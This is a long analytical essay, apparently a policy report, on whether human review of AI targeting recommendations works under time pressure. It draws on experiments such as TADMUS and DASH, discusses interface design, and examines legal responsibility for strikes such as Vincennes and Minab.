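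Other findings suggest the opposite. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) also found that haste made people depend more on the aid, in a simulated search for targets by drone. This worsened results when the aid was unreliable but improved them when it was highly reliable, because people with more time had more chance to reject good advice. In the alien experiment, hurried participants scored 74 per cent with advice and 51 per cent without. Swaroop and colleagues also describe a study by Cao and others in which giving people less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced reliance, perhaps because they kept their first answer.

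A commander who wants the most correct decisions per hour may therefore gain when hurried reviewers follow an accurate machine. But that gain comes from the machine's accuracy, and reviewers who follow it more closely whether it is right or wrong are a weaker check on it.

Researchers have rarely tested soldiers. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either four or 15 seconds to decide on simulated drone strikes. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants felt less responsible with AI advice than without it (69 against 75), and less responsible with four seconds than with 15 (71 against 73). The paper reports no effect of time or AI on how often they attacked, and does not separate good advice from bad.

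### Fast judgement at its best

Experienced people can sometimes judge well in seconds. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as a familiar kind, thought of an action that usually worked, imagined carrying it out and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

Klein's best-known naval example comes from the 1991 Gulf War. An air-warfare officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester saw a radar contact coming from the Kuwaiti coast, on a route that returning American aircraft also used. He felt almost at once that it was a missile, and the ship shot it down. He was right but could not explain how he had known. Klein proposed that the missile flew lower than the aircraft, so it emerged later from the radar clutter near the coast, and the officer noticed the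 difference without being aware of it.

The officer had watched many aircraft fly that route, and without that experience his certainty would have been little reason to trust his judgement. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, whose research documented errors of intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The situation must contain regular patterns that point to the right answer, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people also feel sure when these conditions are missing.

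Air defence can meet the first condition when friendly aircraft keep to known routes. Real engagements are so rare that it can meet the second only through realistic exercises. Someone who approves strikes from a list is in a worse position, because they may never learn which buildings held civilians. Even a thousand approvals would then give them little practice at judging targets.

Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which gives some support for the value of experience. But relying on it less is useful only if the estimates they rejected were wrong, and that analysis did not test this.

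### What the DASH exercises measured

The US Air Force has compared the speed of machines and staffs in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams and military operators met in Las Vegas for three two-week events in 2025.

DASH 2, in July, focused on matching weapons to targets. A general involved said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked, such as using an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000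 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem. A person who spent one minute on each would need five hours to review them. Even with ten options, checking each one for 90 seconds would use up 15 of the nearly 16 minutes saved. Amoroso and colleagues see the same difficulty in nuclear early warning, where checking whether a detection is real may use up the minutes that AI saves.

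DASH 3, held in September, covered whole courses of action, such as protecting a drifting ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that AI systems needed less than a minute and people needed about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

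This result is impressive, but it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. The exercise's director gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put operators under stress and given them problems outside their usual training, with about 20 pages of new material to absorb. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all the data beforehand. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

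The two exercises measured the number and quality of the options that people and machines produced, and how fast they produced them. Researchers also recorded the operators' workload in DASH 2. The published results do not include how many of the machine's bad options the operators caught, how many good ones they rejected or how long they took to decide. One participant called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and said working with them increased her trust. To test a veto, the Air Force would have to plant faulty plans among the good ones and vary the time for review.

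It has since moved on to linking several decisions together, in a May 2026 event called MASH, according to AFRL's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teaming. The missing measurement matters more when decisions are linked, because a bad option that someone accepts early becomes the starting point for the next step.

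### A medical test for independent review

American medical regulation treats lack of time as a reason not to rely on human review. A 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for a plain account of what data the software used, how it reached its recommendation, how well it has performed and what patient information is missing.

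The FDA considers that software for time-critical decisions fails the test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for such a review. The agency kept this position when it revised its guidance in January 2026, though it relaxed some other limits, such as its objection to software that offers only one recommendation. Software that fails is not banned, but its maker cannot avoid device regulation by citing the clinician as a safeguard, and may have to show the FDA that the product itself is safe and effective.

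Under a military version of the FDA's test, a force could still use an AI adviser that leaves its user 15 seconds, but would have to justify it by the adviser's own error rate. The test would be less effective against time pressure that commanders choose to impose, because it is based on the maker's intended use. A program designed for a half-hour review could pass, and a headquarters could then allow its staff 20 seconds per target.

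### Does speed force delegation?

Many people think that human review of military AI cannot last, whatever its merits. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In war, the side that decides faster has an advantage.
2. Adversaries will use AI to decide faster.
3. Real human review takes time that AI does not need.
4. So a force that keeps real review will fall behind.
5. No force can accept falling behind.
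6. So forces will have to let machines decide, whether or not a human still presses a button.

The second premise is plausible. The first is clearly true in missile defence but much less obvious for a planned strike on a building. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, objects that judgement in war has never been only about deciding quickly, and that faster targeting also spreads mistakes faster. A force that hits 1,000 targets in a day has gained less than it seems if many of them were empty or civilian.

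The third premise is true of each review, but a review delays an operation only if the operation has to wait for it. Staff can check fixed targets before a war, and 42 reviewers can work at the same time. If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, staff can spend ten minutes checking it and still finish sooner than before. Defenders of the argument can reply that the enemy will skip the check. That may be decisive against mobile launchers, where a force that insists on a full check will sometimes act too late.

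The fifth premise is that any loss of speed is unacceptable, but armies already accept delays to avoid shooting their own aircraft or to obey the law. Whether another delay is worth accepting depends on how much harm it would cause and how much harm it would prevent by reducing errors. Both differ greatly between decisions about missiles and decisions about supplies.

So the argument works for some imposed deadlines but fails for most chosen ones. Where it works, humans can still decide beforehand where and against what the machine may fire, and stop it if conditions change. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In a 15-second window, control lies mainly in the decisions made beforehand. If an officer must also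 approve each shot, the force should not count that approval as a second safeguard unless tests show that officers catch errors in that time.

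## What the screen shows and in what order

Half an hour is enough to check a target only if the reviewer can find information to check it against. If the screen shows only a label, coordinates and two buttons, an officer can reject the target but has nothing on the screen to base that decision on.

Anything a designer adds to that screen should look different when the recommendation is wrong. An altitude reading does, because it rises for a climbing airliner and falls for a diving fighter, but the large screens on Vincennes did not show altitude. The IFF display on Gettysburg did not meet this standard, because a blank could mean either an enemy missile or a broken set.

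### The display the Navy built after Vincennes

The US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after two opposite mistakes. Vincennes fired at a harmless aircraft, and a year earlier the frigate Stark had held fire against a dangerous one. A display that only made captains more cautious about firing would have helped Vincennes but hurt Stark.

Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why captains find aircraft hard to judge. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally no threat and one below 10,000 feet is more worrying, but many fly in between. About a dozen facts bear on what an aircraft is and what its pilot intends, and two or three of them are rarely enough to tell. How a reading has changed is often more useful than its current value.

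In early simulator tests with the Navy's existing displays, experienced officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some stuck to their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, attribute many of these errors to limits of memory and attention. The Vincennes crew made similar errors in combat, though the officers in these tests were in no danger.

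The TADMUS team therefore built a display that reduced how much officers had to remember and left the decisions to them. It used data the ship already had. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance and replayed its path each time an officer selected the aircraft. An arrow showed whether it was climbing or descending. Another panel, "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current view of the aircraft, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept that view, for example that the aircraft was armed. Alerts showed how long ago they had occurred instead of the clock time, because officers cared about their age.

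Officers tested an earlier version of this design, which already had the altitude plot and the basis-for-assessment panel. Eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer, ran four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with this version beside their usual display and two without it. The scenarios presented many contacts in a short time, and many were ambiguous. With the added display, teams identified more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks, but not at the last one. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and spent less time asking each other about speed, altitude and identity.

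These results are more relevant to Stark than to Vincennes because the scoring rewarded defensive action against real threats. The paper doesn't report how many harmless aircraft teams attacked, so readers can't calculate how well teams told threats from harmless aircraft. Teams issued about as many warnings with the display as without it, which mildly suggests that the display didn't just make them more aggressive. Officers thought the basis-for-assessment panel would help them avoid shooting at friendly and neutral aircraft, but the experiment didn't measure this or separate the effects of the panels.

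### What happens if the officer does nothing

An unanswered recommendation lapses under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception. Suppose reviewer C faces the usual 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, but is too busy to answer them all and leaves one in five of both the right and the wrong ones unanswered.

| If C does not answer | Wrong actions taken | Right actions blocked |
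|---|---|---|
| The machine waits (consent) | 32 | 216 |
| The machine acts (exception) | 52 | 36 |

Consent prevents 20 more wrong actions and blocks 180 more right ones, so it is the better default only if taking a wrong action is more than nine times as bad as blocking a right one. That condition is much more likely to hold for a strike on a building, which staff can propose again tomorrow, than for the interception of an incoming missile.

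Experiments comparing the two arrangements are few and small. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), 12 people each supervised four simulated armed drones, with three people at each of four levels of automation. The group at the highest level, management by exception, did best on several measures. According to the paper's summary, this group also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake, but the detailed results show no significant difference, and there were only eight such errors across all four groups.

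Workload made a clearer difference, since seven of the eight errors came in the busier of two scenarios. In each case the operator attacked a target that headquarters had already cancelled. The cancellation had appeared as a red message in a chat window, with a sound. Each operator had about three chances to make this mistake in the busier scenario, or 36 in all, so roughly one cancellation in five failed to stop the attack. Even a brightly coloured correction is easy to miss when it appears in a different window from the plan.

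Mitchell and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Ruff and others, in which people supervising several drones did better under consent than under exception or full manual control. The later study had three people in each group, too few to overturn that result.

Requiring consent does not ensure that people notice what they are consenting to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which the automation needed their approval. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the air traffic controller's instruction or between the instruction and the automation's proposed action. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action proceed, especially when short of time. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

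According to Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments and look mainly at the ones that should confirm what they expect. An officer approving a strike could similarly check carefully that the coordinates match the building without asking what the building is.

### Choosing between options, and the effort of refusing

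If the screen shows a single recommendation, the officer can only accept or reject it. Adding options may not give the officer more freedom, because they can all depend on the same label. For example, an officer may be able to choose between a cruise missile, a drone and a jet to attack a building labelled "barracks", but if the building is actually a school, all three options are attacks on a school. The extra options that help an officer veto an attack are to wait and to say that there is not enough information.

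People may not use a "not enough information" button even if the screen offers one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost stopped people from giving that answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. When accuracy earned a reward, they asked for the advice less and admitted ignorance somewhat more, but still far less than people without AI. So superiors probably need to treat pressing the button as good work.

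Refusing can also take longer than approving. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats reliance on AI as a choice people make by weighing its benefits against drawbacks such as mental effort. By that reasoning, a screen that requires one click to approve a target and a written justification to refuse it will encourage approval. Suppose an officer must decide on 100 targets in a 12-hour shift and each refusal takes ten extra minutes. Refusing ten targets would take an extra 100 of the shift's 720 minutes. The designer could balance this by asking the officer to enter a fact before approving too, such as the date of the latest image. But if the screen offered a menu of ready-made reasons, officers would probably click whatever was easiest, as doctors did with the hospital menus.

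### Whether explanations expose mistakes

Early results were discouraging for the many designers who hoped that people would catch an AI's errors if they could see its reasons. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. On the meals the AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw its advice with an explanation. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the harm may have come from the advice itself.

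The 2022 paper on costs and benefits argued for explanations. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), its five studies of 731 people found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. That condition is hard to meet in a strike. A paragraph on why the software identified a building as a barracks does not make the building easier to check, but a recent photograph might.

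In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with AI suggestions in several formats, including written reasoning and highlighted text. Wrong suggestions led people into error in every format, though tutors resisted them better than the public did in most formats. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the most misleading format depended on the reader's experience with AI. When the AI was wrong, written explanations persuaded 73 per cent of people new to AI to switch to its answer, compared with 37 per cent of those with experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group most often, at 59 per cent.

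The most informative recent experiment tested a screen that shows what each kind of data suggests, a design that seems ideal for a command post. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation.

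| What people saw | Wrong advice refused | Right advice refused | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 11.6 points |
| Verdict, separate assessments and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 12.8 points |

With the fuller screen, people agreed with the AI more often, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong barely changed. They made more correct decisions because the AI was usually right. Out of 1,000 pieces of advice, they would accept about 72 more right ones and about 20 more wrong ones. The fuller screen therefore does net harm if acting on wrong advice is more than 3.6 times as bad as refusing right advice.

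Agreement between the two assessments caused most of the change. When they agreed, showing them cut refusals of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25 per cent, although the AI was no more accurate in those cases. When they disagreed, showing them made no difference. Both assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was poor evidence that the advice was right, as was agreement between Patriot batteries that may have suffered the same interference. A targeting screen that showed "barracks" beside the imagery, the signals and the database could be just as persuasive if all three labels came from one old entry.

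A confidence figure has a similar weakness. Buçinca and colleagues showed some people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and these people did no better than those who saw only an explanation. This was one small test, and a figure that closely matched the AI's real accuracy might still help. Even then, it would reflect only the data the software had. A model may be right to be 95 per cent sure that a ten-year-old photograph shows a barracks, but the building may have changed use since then.

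Sensor faults need a separate place on the screen. The revised TADMUS design automatically marked a weapon as unavailable in the weapons list when it stopped working. An IFF display could likewise distinguish "no reply" from "this set is not working", a distinction Gettysburg's crew needed. The Patriot battery's screen could also have shown that nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. But it could not have shown that the Tornado's IFF was broken, because even the Tornado's cockpit gave no sign of that.

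### Committing to a judgement first

Another approach, called "cognitive forcing," is meant to keep people from quickly accepting the machine's answer, for example by making them commit to their own before they see it. Buçinca and colleagues tested that design and two others, one that made people click to see the advice and one that made them wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who got the advice and explanation at once and 49 per cent for people who had no AI. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that committing first works better than waiting.

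Forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 57 per cent with it and 56 per cent without. Since forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong, those totals imply that it lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong and the same differences held, forcing would be worthwhile only if following bad advice was more than about 2.4 times as bad as missing good advice. Following bad advice is probably that much worse in most strikes on buildings.

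People found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less on average, though the difference in liking could be due to chance. The designs most helped people who enjoy thinking hard, so a military might see little benefit among the reviewers who most need the help.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own answer first were no better protected from the AI's errors. When that step was removed, they relied on the AI more, perhaps to save effort. A command that drops the step on busy days might therefore review AI recommendations less well than if it had never introduced the step.

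Whether a wait is practical depends on the deadline. If ten reviewers split 1,000 fixed targets, a 30-second wait on each target would take up 50 minutes of each reviewer's 12-hour day, which seems acceptable. A Patriot crew with only 15 seconds cannot wait that long. Committing to a judgment before seeing the machine's also adds no independence if the officer and the machine both take the label "naval storehouse" from the same database.

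### An approval screen for an old entry

Suppose an AI system recommends a strike on a building that was listed in the database as a naval storehouse ten years ago and has since become a school. The left column shows an invented but plausible approval screen, and the right column shows how a designer could reveal that the listing is out of date.

| Original screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|
| Naval storehouse | Naval storehouse, from a database entry ten years old |
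| Status: validated | Reviewed four times since; no new evidence recorded |
| One image, undated | Oldest and newest images side by side, with their ages |
| No outside sources | Public map: primary school |
| Approve or reject | Approve, hold for new evidence, or reject |

A "last reviewed" date alone would make an entry look current even if the evidence behind it was old. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting its entry, so the screen should show the age of the evidence as well as the date when somebody last confirmed the label.

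This design can catch a change in a building's use if the change shows in a newer image or an outside source. It would not catch a mistake an analyst made last week, because that entry would look new. It would also miss families who took shelter in a storehouse after the latest image, or who live in one without any sign visible from above. All of these could still be shared-data errors, and even an excellent reviewer might miss the last two.

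The value of showing an entry's age also depends on how many entries are old. Suppose that 24 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that 400 entries are old, including 20 of the wrong ones. An officer who holds every old entry stops 20 of the 24 errors (83%) and delays 380 of the 976 valid strikes (39%), a discrimination of 44 percentage points. This policy is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 19 times as bad as a delay. If 900 entries are old, including 22 of the wrong ones, the same policy stops 92% of the errors but delays 90% of the valid strikes, a discrimination of only about two points. The officer then needs the images or the map to tell which old entries are wrong.

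Even a clear screen cannot help with a commander who sees the problem and goes ahead, as CNN's sources say commanders did in Iran.

### When more information makes decisions worse

Some designers would object that a hurried officer needs less on the screen. In a study by Mitchell and colleagues, for example, one version of a drone display highlighted future periods when the operator would have too much to do and suggested ways to lighten the load. In the busy scenario, its users did worst. They tried to repair the whole schedule, repeatedly asked to move deadlines, and neglected drones that needed attention at once. Only three people used this version, and in the quieter scenario they did about as well as everyone else.

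Crowded screens can also hide important facts. Olson describes a flight simulator study in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the right page still missed an error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. But a simpler display can leave out information that users need. Cummings and colleagues showed military users two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The users said the detailed one was too much work, but the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem.

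The objection is a good reason to limit what the screen shows, but it does not justify showing only the conclusion. The TADMUS teams had an extra display and still needed to ask each other fewer questions. An arrow for climbing or descending adds one symbol and saves the officer from comparing two numbers from memory. Officers found the text-heavy panels harder to use, and said the basis-for-assessment panel helped when they had time for it. In a 15-second window, the screen might therefore show only the arrow and any sensor fault.

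For a fixed target, most of the evidence can go on a second page. The first page should show the age of the entry and any conflict with another source, because an officer who sees only "naval storehouse, validated" has no reason to open the second.

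## Who answers for an approved recommendation

A commander who approves a strike is legally responsible for that decision, even if software proposed the target. Whether the decision was lawful depends on how much care the commander took and what they knew. An AI adviser affects both, because it supplies much of the information and its good record gives people a reason to check less.

### What the law requires of a commander

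The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not joined the treaty, but *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats these duties as customary law that binds the country anyway.

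What is feasible depends on the time and means available. A Patriot crew with 15 seconds can do little more than look at the screen. Central Command had far longer to check the building in Minab, and Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data with a duty to do everything feasible.

Courts judge commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time. Lawyers often name this rule after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because his mistake was reasonable. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders have to decide on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". That includes facts an officer could have learned by asking. This standard is closer to the test that investigators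 applied to Gettysburg's captain than to Admiral Crowe's defence of Captain Rogers.

Lawyers also ask what a competent commander would have decided in the same position. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI advisers can distort that judgement. If the software gives a first estimate of civilian deaths, a commander may stay close to that number even when later information suggests a different one. The standard could also become circular, because once every commander relies on the software, doing so counts as competent, whether or not anyone has tested how often it is wrong.

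Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that the duty to verify covers the AI adviser as well as the target, so commanders must assess how reliable the system is. A single commander can hardly do this in the middle of a campaign, but the headquarters that adopts the system can measure its errors and report the results to commanders. Marta Bo, a lawyer interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says that planners choose which datasets such a system uses and can set it to flag old data. In her view, failing to do so would itself breach the duty of precaution.

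### When a mistake becomes a crime

A commander can break the duty to verify without committing a war crime, which also requires a guilty state of mind. Lawyers disagree about which state of mind is enough. The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court and which the United States has not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security concludes that an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* counts reckless violations as war crimes too, as did the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

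Bo thinks the failure to verify the Minab target was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the people responsible at least consciously accepted the risk. That conclusion seems hasty, because a reviewer who trusted the label "naval facility" may never have thought about schools, and even gross carelessness is different from knowingly taking a risk.

Both legal analyses relied on the preliminary inquiry, which described a targeting mistake. CNN's July report that commanders had bypassed warnings about old data makes recklessness more plausible, because someone who reads that the intelligence is years out of date and goes ahead to save time has accepted some risk. But the warnings covered targets across Iran, so they are weak evidence that a commander knew what this building was.

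Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander who should have known of the crimes in the circumstances meets the knowledge requirement. Just Security describes a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, but Article 28 applies that test to civilian superiors. The doctrine still requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot commit one, and a subordinate who honestly believed a wrong label probably has not committed one either. A subordinate's honest mistake can therefore protect everyone higher in the chain of command from this charge.

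American military law sets a lower bar, since Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty even when it is only negligent. A prosecutor has to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge for Minab. But it applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst or a software company. The prosecutor also has to accuse a particular person, which is difficult when several people reviewed the same entry and each left it unchanged.

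### Policies written for weapons

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but it does not specify what level of judgement is appropriate. American diplomats told the UN weapons talks in 2018 that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon and can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A force could meet that standard even if the operator at the console were reviewer A, who approves everything.

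The directive covers some AI systems that make recommendations but not others. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds, tracks and prioritises possible targets while an operator chooses which to engage, which describes Patriot in its semiautomatic mode. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven does not itself fire weapons. The policy could therefore cover a wrong label on a Patriot screen but not the same label on a Maven screen. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects sensors to shooters as a weapon system in its own right.

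A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* noted that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could change such a weapon's category by changing an instruction, without any new engineering.

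Congress has considered a more detailed proposal. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. These requirements are easier to check than whether judgement was "appropriate". But a stop button would meet the intervention requirement even if nobody had time to use it, so the rule could still permit a nominal veto.

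The UN talks have the same limit as the directive. Dorsey notes that since 2013, states meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed only lethal autonomous weapons. Their draft text of November 2024 describes a system that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user in the execution of these tasks". An officer who clicks "approve" after only a glance has arguably intervened. A treaty with that definition would exclude most AI advisers and give states a reason to keep a human approval step just to fall outside the definition.

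The law still covers advisers, because Article 57 applies to an attack however the target was found. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners and finds "one legal substrate" beneath them.

### If everyone relied reasonably on the machine

Suppose a commander uses a well-tested adviser, takes every feasible precaution, and still approves a strike on a family home. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Applied to an AI adviser, the argument goes like this:

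1. People are to blame for a death only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. The commander relied reasonably on the adviser, so could not have foreseen that this recommendation was wrong.
3. The developers could not have foreseen it either, because the system learned from data and other people decided where to use it.
4. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish software.
5. So nobody is to blame for the death.

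The first premise is ambiguous because foreseeing a particular death is different from foreseeing that some such death will happen. If an adviser is wrong about one target in 1,000, an officer who approves a single target can reasonably expect the adviser to be right. But a headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets has a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake, assuming the errors are independent. Whoever decided to deploy the adviser could have foreseen that. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said their superiors knew from a sample that about one name in ten was wrong.

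Foreseeing some mistakes does not make a commander blameworthy, because people also choose wrong targets without software. Blame depends on whether the error rate was too high for the stakes, and whether a check that the force could realistically have carried out would have lowered it. Both questions concern a decision that somebody usually had plenty of time to make.

The person who set the pace may also be responsible. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) objects to putting the whole burden on a final operator who lacks the time or information to contest the machine's recommendation. It proposes asking whether the operator could explain the recommendation, had time to assess it and really made the decision. If the answer is no because headquarters allowed 20 seconds per target, headquarters can hardly call the error unforeseeable, since its time limit kept the operator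 from foreseeing it.

The argument's second premise fails in Minab, because the reliance was not reasonable if a check was feasible and nobody made it. The Tornado shootdown comes closer to a real gap in responsibility, because the crew had a minute at most and the aircraft's IFF gave no reply. But other people had sent the battery to war without its communications equipment and had trained its crews to trust the system.

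The third premise understates developers' responsibility. According to MyJoyOnline, Palantir's position is that militaries decide how to use its targeting software. Militaries do decide whether to strike, but developers decide whether the screen shows how old each label is. Even if developers cannot predict that a particular label will be wrong, they can predict that some labels will be out of date.

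States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whether or not anyone finds a guilty individual. Human Rights Watch says a government that violates the laws of war must investigate and make full reparation, including compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. A payment from the treasury blames nobody, but answering for a death also includes explaining it, compensating the families and fixing the fault, and a state can do all of these without identifying a culprit.

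A smaller gap in responsibility remains, because errors can occur even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. This gap existed before AI advisers. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Air Force's inspector general found no crime, only "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). An AI adviser can widen the gap by adding a step at which each person may assume that the machine or someone else has already checked.

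Bo worries that opaque software will make it harder to trace what went wrong, which is a serious concern with a learned classifier. In Minab, though, journalists traced the wrong label to a database entry within two weeks. Since then, the main obstacle to finding out who was responsible has been that a report has not been published.

### Where the blame has fallen

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish expects blame to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, an operator who had little control protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on operators' errors than on the systems that had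 confused them.

The military record fits this idea only in part.

| Incident | What followed for individuals |
|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No discipline |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Army board recommended a reprimand; nobody disciplined |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | Nobody punished |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain removed from command |
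| Minab, 2026 | Findings still unpublished in mid-October |

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had one officer's letter of censure withdrawn after the Vincennes inquiry. Carlucci accepted that the crew had made mistakes but said none was due to negligence. The Kabul strike also ended without punishment for the military personnel involved, according to Air Force Times' *No military personnel will be punished for Afghanistan air strike* (2021).

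The Patriot tactical director comes closest here to being a moral crumple zone. The Army board wanted to reprimand the director, while the people who had set up the automatic mode and cut the training were further from the event.

The case of Gettysburg's captain fits less well, because investigators found that he had enough information to hold fire. Elish's warning still applies to his removal, because removing a captain does not repair an IFF fault that also affected other ships, and it can make the problem look solved.

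In the Vincennes and Kabul cases, blame was spread over so many people that none of them bore it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Such diffusion of blame seems the more likely outcome for an AI-assisted target list, which passes through many more people than a missile engagement does. However, six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Belgrade bombing shows that an agency can find individuals to punish for an outdated map if it wants to.

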